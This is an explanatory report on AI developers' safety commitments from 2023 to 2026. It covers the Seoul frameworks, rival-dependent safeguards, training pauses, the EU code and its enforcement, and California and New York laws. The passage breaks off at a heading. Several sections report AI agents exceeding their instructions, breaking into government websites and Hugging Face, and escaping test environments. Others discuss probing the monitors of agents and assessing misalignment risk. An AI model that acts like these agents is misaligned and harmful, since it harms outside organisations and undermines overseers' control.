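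Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI's bounty programme excluded problems with its models, but Wang and colleagues said that it had expanded to include them and gave OpenAI both available points. They cite a 2023 OpenAI document, so a change after the anniversary does not readily explain the difference. People who study these companies closely have little chance of judging a company's insider-threat programme if they cannot agree on whether a public programme covers its main product.

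### After the change of administration

The commitments survived the change of president in 2025, at least formally. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) had called them "an important bridge to government action" and promised an executive order on AI. President Biden signed that order in October 2023 and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that the companies' voluntary commitments "were not undone".

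The 2023 pledges were meant to last only until regulation arrived. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said in July 2023 that he would build on them with legislation, but by December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI. California's SB 53 covers some of the same issues, but the text of the pledges does not make clear whether a state law is enough to end them. Governments have meanwhile moved on to newer pledges, including the 2024 pledge to publish safety frameworks and the 2026 US accord.

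## What became of the 2024 Seoul promises on safety frameworks?

Ten of the 16 companies that promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework had done so by December 2025. They included the leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But all three now allow their safeguards to depend partly on how careful their rivals are, and Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals do not.

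### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories repeated most of the 2023 White House promises, and each also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced it. It also had to explain how the company would keep risks below the thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could keep the risks below the thresholds, the signatories would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

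The White House text contained nothing as demanding, since it never tied the decision to release a model to test results. But each company chose its own thresholds, and the Seoul text named nobody to check them. It also allowed the companies' approaches to "evolve", provided they explained the changes publicly. That permission covers the paragraph containing the promise to stop, so a company can argue that it may weaken even this promise without breaking the agreement, as long as it gives its reasons.

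### Who published a framework

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of published frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 of them, including those of Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original 16 signatories. The table shows which original signatories had a framework by December 2025, and whether METR found that it included the three most important elements of the Seoul text.

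| Signatories | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | No | No |
| IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | No framework | No framework | No framework |

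Only six of the 16 had all three, and a "yes" means only that the framework contains such a provision, however vague.

The missing companies did not catch up. An earlier list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows the same 12 companies in March 2025, a month after the deadline. In the meantime, several of the listed companies revised their frameworks, and xAI replaced a draft with a finished version. Inflection's absence matters less than those of Mistral and Zhipu, which were still developing large models. Inflection had signed in Seoul two months after Microsoft hired most of its staff, and it was no longer trying to compete with the leading developers.

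The Seoul agreement probably had some effect on the companies that did publish. Anthropic had a framework from September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs by the time of the summit, so these three would have passed the basic test without signing anything. The other seven published afterwards. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published in early February 2025, within days of the deadline, which is hard to explain unless the deadline mattered. Google DeepMind also published a second version on 4 February, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025).

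This is better evidence of a changed practice than anything in the White House record, although the practice in question is publishing a document.

### How a threshold works

OpenAI's threshold for dangerous hacking ability is a good example because one of the company's models may have reached it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability that could cause "severe harm", meaning the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The three are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and each has a High threshold and a Critical one.

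A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders. The group considers the test scores but isn't bound by them. It can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper study, perhaps with outside experts.

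Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. One rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has worked out what safeguards would be sufficient. OpenAI's management can reject the group's recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee, and nobody outside the company has a vote.

#### The threshold in use

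In August 2026, OpenAI announced preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, but some training of Astra continued in environments that met new security requirements.

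Whether this counts as halting development depends on how one reads the framework. OpenAI could say that it had now specified the safeguards a Critical model needs and was entitled to continue under them. A critic could reply that the company kept training a model it suspected was Critical while still moving much of the work to the secure environments. The question is harder to settle because OpenAI said only that Astra "may" have reached the threshold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes this possibility as a firm determination.

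The framework still seems to have influenced OpenAI's actions. Forlini reports that the company had never before paused any part of development over safety. OpenAI also tightened its monitoring of Astra after deciding on 7 August that the model might be Critical. The July attack on Hugging Face by other OpenAI models is another possible explanation, and the company gave both as reasons in its announcement.

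The new precautions were expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A competitor that skipped monitoring could use that computing power for training or serving customers, which helps explain why companies have started adding provisions about their rivals to their frameworks.

### How the promises came to depend on rivals

#### OpenAI

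Before April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). The revised framework dropped that scale and allows the release of a model rated High if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the danger. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, but the new wording is vaguer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, called the revised structure more sensible but objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

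The 2025 version also contains a section on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what already exists. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own. It must first confirm the other release and judge that weakening its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

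These conditions do limit OpenAI, but they tie its minimum safeguards to those of its least careful rival. If safeguards could be scored out of 100, with OpenAI at 80 and a rival at 40, the last condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 41. Only OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk would prevent that.

#### Google DeepMind

In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The overview of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) replaces that general warning with a milder point, that some safeguards protect society only if every relevant developer uses them.

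Google's rules for releasing a model now depend partly on its rivals. When Google decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it can consider the capabilities and safeguards of similar public models. Under the framework, if those models have few safeguards, the risk added by Google's release "is likely low". Google can also accept a level of security for its model weights because it matches what others apply to similar models. Unlike OpenAI's framework, the passage does not require Google to announce that it has relied on a rival's weak safeguards, or to keep its own safeguards stronger than that rival's.

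Google DeepMind made other parts of its framework stricter. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, reports that the company now starts assessing some risks when models are less capable and has raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-funded criminals.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic changed its policy the most. In the original 2023 version, the company promised that if a model reached a certain level of ability, it would not go further without a matching level of protection. As late as October 2024, Anthropic reaffirmed in a revision that it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

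Anthropic had begun to loosen details before it changed the principle. In March 2025 it abandoned a commitment to define the tests for each new level of danger before developing models at the level below. In May 2025, the same month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" protections, it dropped the requirement that they prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers in question came mostly from widespread misuse. The change may have been reasonable, but it made the standard easier to meet just as the company had to meet it.

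Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite removed the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: it could not tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had not followed with rules of their own, and no company could meet the highest security standards alone. It cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". The company also blamed "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost. According to PC Gamer, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

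Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do whatever other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits Anthropic to delaying a model in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of its researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.
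- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until it at least matches them.

Neither provision covers what seems the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. Under a third, Anthropic will try to copy a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, but does not commit to delaying anything in the meantime. In April 2026 the company added that it might also pause in other circumstances, but did not promise to.

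GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* emphasises that Anthropic did not cut the protections it already had, though it also says its writers' first reaction was "rather negative". The company added published risk reports and a public list of safety goals against which it will grade itself. The old policy allowed revisions, so Anthropic broke no rule by changing it. But the promise to pause was valuable to outsiders only if it would survive competition, and Anthropic gave competition as a reason for removing the promise.

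#### What conditional promises do to the case for concentration

A promise to hold back if everyone else does can be a sensible way to start an agreement. It protects a careful company from falling behind a careless one, the danger the racing model describes, and it gives rivals a reason to join. The condition is also easier to satisfy when there are few developers. If each rival independently had an 80% chance of being able to prove its safeguards were strong, Anthropic's condition would hold about 51% of the time with three rivals and 13% with nine.

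Even in the concentrated market, then, it would fail half the time, although each company is quite likely to be careful. Evidence is also a problem, because Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information to know which situation it is in. Developers describe their thresholds differently and withhold many details, and a company that wants to keep going can easily find the evidence about its rivals unconvincing.

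### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

A published framework is useful to outsiders only if the company also reports how it applied the framework. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling it experimental. It did not publish a model card (a summary of a model's abilities and safety tests) until about three weeks later. The first card was short, and critics complained that it contained too little information about testing for severe risks.

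In August 2025 Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous checks, with Britain's AI Security Institute among the outside testers.

The reply does not fully answer the complaint, which was about when Google disclosed its tests as well as whether it ran them. But the Seoul text is too loose to prove a breach. It calls for "public transparency" about how companies implement their frameworks but sets no deadline, and it lets them withhold sensitive commercial information. The signatories also reaffirmed the practice of reporting their models' capabilities and limitations, again without saying when.

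The word "experimental" caused much of the trouble, because a company could use it to release a model to millions of people and delay the documentation. Google's 2026 framework is clearer on testing, though not on publication. It requires an assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, except for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers. A release to the general public would be hard to justify under that exception.

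### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in the second half of 2026, which is the best evidence against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. In late September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for a second time, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorization. On 28 September it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI was worried about unauthorized behaviour.

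OpenAI gave up something real by doing this, because its annual developer conference was the next day and a new flagship would have been the obvious thing to announce. But the delay was short, and the company released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

The cause of the decision is less clear. Jain's statement does not mention a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, so although the case shows that OpenAI was willing to wait, it does not show that a written promise made it do so. The company was also under unusual pressure. State attorneys general had demanded in August that it stop dangerous testing, and its president was due to discuss safety with President Trump at the White House the day after the announcement. This fits the theory that firms restrain themselves when they fear something worse.

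Anthropic's pause came nine months after it dropped its promise to pause. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developer intends. The company also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, but it continued smaller-scale research.

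The pause may not delay dangerous capabilities by much. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, models the training delay as postponing them by a median of two to three days. The pause could still be worthwhile if Anthropic fixes serious weaknesses during those six weeks, a benefit that such an estimate would not include.

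Outsiders cannot see whether a company has stopped training a model, only whether it has released one. They have to take both companies' word for most of this restraint, including how much of the research that "continued" would have been part of the paused work. Neither company bound itself to pause again, so a rival that wanted to match them would have only their recent behaviour to rely on.

### What an outside reviewer could verify

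Anthropic's risk reports offer a way to check such claims, because the company has let METR see more than it publishes. The company's 2026 policy requires an outside review if a report covers "highly capable" models and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one. Anthropic began arranging reviews before the policy required them for its models. Reviewers may criticize the report and the company, but they may not disclose confidential information.

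The access has been useful. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Nobody could have discovered them by reading a safety framework.

On 20 October 2026, METR published its most revealing review, which examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company did not intend. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

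That distinction matters for any promise based on thresholds. If the risk is low only because models are weak, it will rise as they improve, and the company may not notice when it does. Anthropic had cited the difficulty of telling whether a model has crossed a threshold as a reason for rewriting its policy.

Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would have been too optimistic, even though Anthropic discloses more than most developers and had invited the review. Outsiders cannot tell how large this gap between public and private evidence is at companies that publish a framework but admit no reviewer.

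## What changes when a code of practice has a law behind it?

A regulator with legal powers can demand evidence that a developer keeps private and fine the developer for withholding it. No government had those powers over the promises companies made to the White House or in Seoul. But the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is backed by the AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but the act binds developers whether or not they sign.

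The EU passed its law first and then used a voluntary code to fill in the details. In California and New York, companies published safety frameworks voluntarily before state law made them compulsory.

### The duties, and two ways to meet them

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official online copy of that part of the act, lists four duties:

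- keep technical documentation of the model and its test results ready for regulators
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data.

Developers that release a model openly, including its weights, are exempt from the first two unless the model poses "systemic risk", the act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

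Article 55, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds four duties for developers of those models. They must evaluate the models, including by attacking them to find flaws; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents "without undue delay"; and protect the models with "an adequate level" of cybersecurity.

The wording is loose, and a company wants to know what "adequate" means before it buys its security systems. Under Article 56, the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, must therefore encourage codes of practice that cover these duties. A developer may rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard, a formal technical standard recognised in EU law, replaces it. A developer that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

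According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission concentrates on checking whether signatories follow the code. Non-signatories must report what they do instead and explain why it satisfies the act, for instance by comparing their measures with the code's. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The code is therefore likely to serve as a benchmark even for companies that reject it.

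The law applies whether or not a developer signs the code, so the developer's decision is simpler than in Segerson and Miceli's model. The developer compares the cost of following the code with the cost of proving compliance another way. If following the code would cost €20 million a year, it signs if it expects the alternative to cost €30 million, but not if it expects €15 million. This limits how strict the code can be, since fewer developers would sign one that went far beyond the act.

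Signing a code gives companies less legal protection than they might expect. In amendments to the act adopted in July 2026, the Council of the EU (2026) and the European Parliament stated that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Following a harmonised standard does create that presumption, so the regulator starts by assuming that the company complies. A company that follows the code has recognised evidence of compliance, but the Commission may still find it insufficient.

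Breaking the code is not automatically illegal. The Commission can fine a signatory for its safety practices only if it finds that the signatory infringed the act. A signatory can also withdraw from the code at any time. Commitments made in a code still have some legal weight, because the Commission must take them into account when it sets a fine, according to Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

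The July amendments also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. That power could have brought the code closer to a rule for everyone. The Commission can still write common rules itself if the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

### How experts drafted the code

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including developers, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They began in autumn 2024 and circulated three drafts for comment. Developers also had their own workshops with the drafters, and some campaigners thought this gave developers too much influence.

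The act had set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, but the experts delivered the final text on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect on 2 August. Companies had little time to adapt, so the AI Office said it would not necessarily treat signatories as having broken the code if they did not carry out every measure immediately.

The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter provides a standard form for documenting a model. The copyright chapter includes commitments to follow websites' machine-readable instructions not to crawl them and to accept complaints from copyright holders. These two chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is for the few whose models pose systemic risk.

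### What the safety chapter demands

The chapter's ten commitments cover the whole life of a model. A developer first writes a safety framework, much as the Seoul signatories promised to do, but must also give the AI Office a copy.

The developer then identifies each model's risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights.

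Next, the developer analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could occur and estimating how likely and severe it would be. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. The developer can skip outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

The developer compares the results with risk levels it defined in advance, leaving a margin for error. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before going further, which may mean delaying or withdrawing the model. The developer must also protect the model's weights from theft, including by its own staff.

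By the time a model is released, the developer sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The public may see much less, because signatories only have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

If something goes wrong, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm.

| Serious incident involving the model | First report due within |
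|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

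These requirements are much more specific than the White House commitment to "work toward" sharing information. Developers still choose their own risk levels and decide what counts as acceptable, as they do in their voluntary frameworks, but they have to justify those choices to a regulator that can ask for the underlying evidence and test the model. METR's review of Anthropic found weaknesses that the public report did not reveal, which suggests that this access could matter a great deal.

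Whether the AI Office can make good use of it is less certain. Forty of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. If 12 companies trained models with systemic risk, there would be three or four of them for each company. In an open letter to EU leaders, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims, including how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in tests.

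### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026 the signatory list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 names:

- **Large US companies and frontier developers:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI
- **Other developers and software companies:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

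xAI appears separately because it signed only the safety and security chapter. About 26 companies had signed by 1 August 2025, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported at the time. The list has become shorter, but none of the big developers that Euronews named has left.

The code's coverage is good but incomplete. CNAS counted seven companies as leading or contending at the frontier. Three of them (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) signed the whole code, and xAI accepted the part on severe risks. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign.

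Meta announced in July 2025, about a week after the code came out, that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the scope of the act. He also argued that it would hold back the development of advanced models in Europe. The first objection seems odd, because the Commission offers the code as a way to reduce uncertainty, but a company may reasonably worry that detailed promises will give regulators more grounds to act against it.

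The claim about scope is more substantial. The code sets detailed requirements for outside evaluation, for instance, while Article 55 refers only to evaluation that reflects "the state of the art". If the state of the art already includes outside evaluation, the code spells out an existing duty rather than adding one.

De Biase (2026) reports in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* that Meta did accept a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. That code has more than 180 signatories, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, but it is also open to many organisations that do not develop models.

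xAI supported the safety chapter but called the copyright rules an overreach. It must now show by other means that it meets the act's transparency and copyright duties. For a government mainly worried about catastrophic risk, allowing companies to sign chapters separately was useful, because an all-or-nothing code might have lost xAI altogether.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and order a company to reduce a risk, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties took effect.

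The maximum fine is €15 million, or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for companies whose turnover exceeds €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it misleading information, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Under the voluntary schemes, a developer risked little by leaving information out.

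#### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, whose law firm represents AI developers in the EU, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 1 September the Commission publicly confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, but did not name them (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). Press reports from early September gave the right number of companies but linked the requests to the date of this confirmation.

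Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions to more than 30 companies concerned copyright. Only some developers of the most advanced models had to explain their safety and security measures for severe risks. The Commission asked them how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release.

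These requests can lead to a formal investigation. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and can fine the company if it ignores that one.

The Commission became more forceful after several companies' AI agents broke into outside systems. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting.

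Here the law achieved something that a promise could not. Under the White House commitments, a company that disclosed too little did not have to disclose more. By late November the Commission was asking the two companies for more details, including how many incidents had occurred and how they had changed their safety practices in response. By early December it had not announced a fine against any developer of a general-purpose model.

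#### Does the act cover a model that escapes during testing?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the act covers these incidents. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, and the act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", and OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the act.

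The code is clearer on this point, because signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. If the narrow reading of the act is correct, the Commission cannot punish OpenAI and Anthropic for failing to manage risks before release, even though both agreed to do so in the code. Meta would then be at least partly right that the code goes beyond the act.

#### Do signatories get easier treatment?

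So far there are only faint signs that signing the code changes how the Commission treats a developer. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the first requests did not go to every developer because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. Those developers may well have been signatories, which have regular contact with the AI Office, but the Commission has not said so.

Other evidence suggests that a company's conduct matters more than its signature. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. OpenAI and Anthropic were questioned about their agents even though both had signed the whole code. Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI had even published an account of how its safety work matched the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

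A fair comparison would look at how the Commission treats a signatory and a non-signatory with similar records. Until that comparison can be made, the promised benefits of signing rest mostly on stated policy.

### From voluntary practice to law in California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, in September 2025. It applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

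These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The Seoul commitments also called for an explanation of changes, but a company could delay that explanation without breaking any law.

SB 53 adds several things that the voluntary frameworks lacked:

- Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it.
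- They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- Large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company.
- Employees who warn of catastrophic risks have legal protection against retaliation.

Companies still choose their own risk thresholds and safeguards. They must describe how they use outside evaluators but do not have to use any. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision.

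SB 53 is also weaker than the Seoul promises in that it does not require a company's framework to say that the company will stop if it cannot make a model safe. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic was able to remove its promise to pause.

Companies can also limit their legal exposure by keeping the document they publish for SB 53 separate from their main safety policy, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do. The state can enforce what a company wrote in that document, but the law may not let it enforce a stricter promise made elsewhere.

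New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban, cut the maximum fines by 90%, and brought the bill close to SB 53.

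The remaining provisions go a little further than California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess large developers and publish annual reports. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no track record yet.

| | EU AI Act and code | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
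| In force | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Part of the code; non-signatories may show compliance in another way | Compulsory for large developers | Compulsory for large developers |
| Who sets the risk thresholds | The developer, which must justify them to the AI Office | The developer | The developer |
| Outside evaluation | Normally required by the code | Not required | Not required |
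| First incident report | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For the developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be several hundred times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. But the Commission has to keep fines proportionate to the infringement, so the actual fine could be lower.

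Turning a voluntary practice into law can help careful companies by making their rivals do some of the same work. Anthropic gave this reason when it endorsed SB 53, warning that developers might otherwise cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A company that already publishes a framework has little more to do under such a law, while a large rival that publishes nothing has to catch up. This reduces free riding on disclosure, but a rival can still write a weaker framework.

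### Did early signatories have more influence over the rules?

Signing early gave companies no say over the original EU code, because the text was final before anyone could sign it. Any developer, including Meta, could take part in the drafting. Signatories may have more influence over later versions. They belong to a taskforce chaired by the AI Office that discusses how to apply the code, and the Commission has promised to share updates with them for consideration. The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, and the companies that joined in 2025 will probably have an advantage when it does.

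In California, the companies influenced the law by example as well as by lobbying. SB 53 requires large developers to do much of what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were already doing when legislators wrote it. The companies may have shaped the law to suit themselves. Legislators may also have chosen those measures because the companies had shown them to be practical, particularly after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

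Even OpenAI, a leading developer, did not get everything it lobbied for. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law contains a much narrower concession. Developers may follow federal incident-reporting rules if the state decides that those rules are at least as strict as its own.

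## What has the United States government obtained from six companies without a law?

By December 2026 the federal government had a signed promise from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to set up four layers of safety checks, and the companies had agreed start dates. That is more than the White House obtained in 2023, when it arranged no monitoring. But the accord gives the government no way to penalise a company that breaks the promise, and it does not require any company to publish what its auditor finds.

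### From an invitation to an accord

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of the most capable models before their release. He had revoked President Biden's AI order 17 months earlier. Biden's order placed requirements on developers, while companies can decline Trump's review, so the new order is not quite the full circle that PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes. Meta came under pressure to take part. The administration had a testing framework by August but did not publish it, so outsiders could not tell what a review involved or what would count as failing one.

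Meanwhile, three of the eventual signatories disclosed that their models had got out of control during testing, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI reported tests in which models had gone beyond the environment meant to contain them.

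On 29 September senior executives of the six companies met Trump at the White House and signed the accord. It is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the wording and gives the title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The accord is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use instead of "artificial intelligence". xAI is now part of SpaceX, so later government statements name SpaceX as the signatory.

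Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had made the 2023 commitments. This may be partly because the accord addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models, and CNAS listed neither company among the leaders or contenders in that field. However, Nvidia signed even though CNAS did not list it either.

### The four layers and their deadlines

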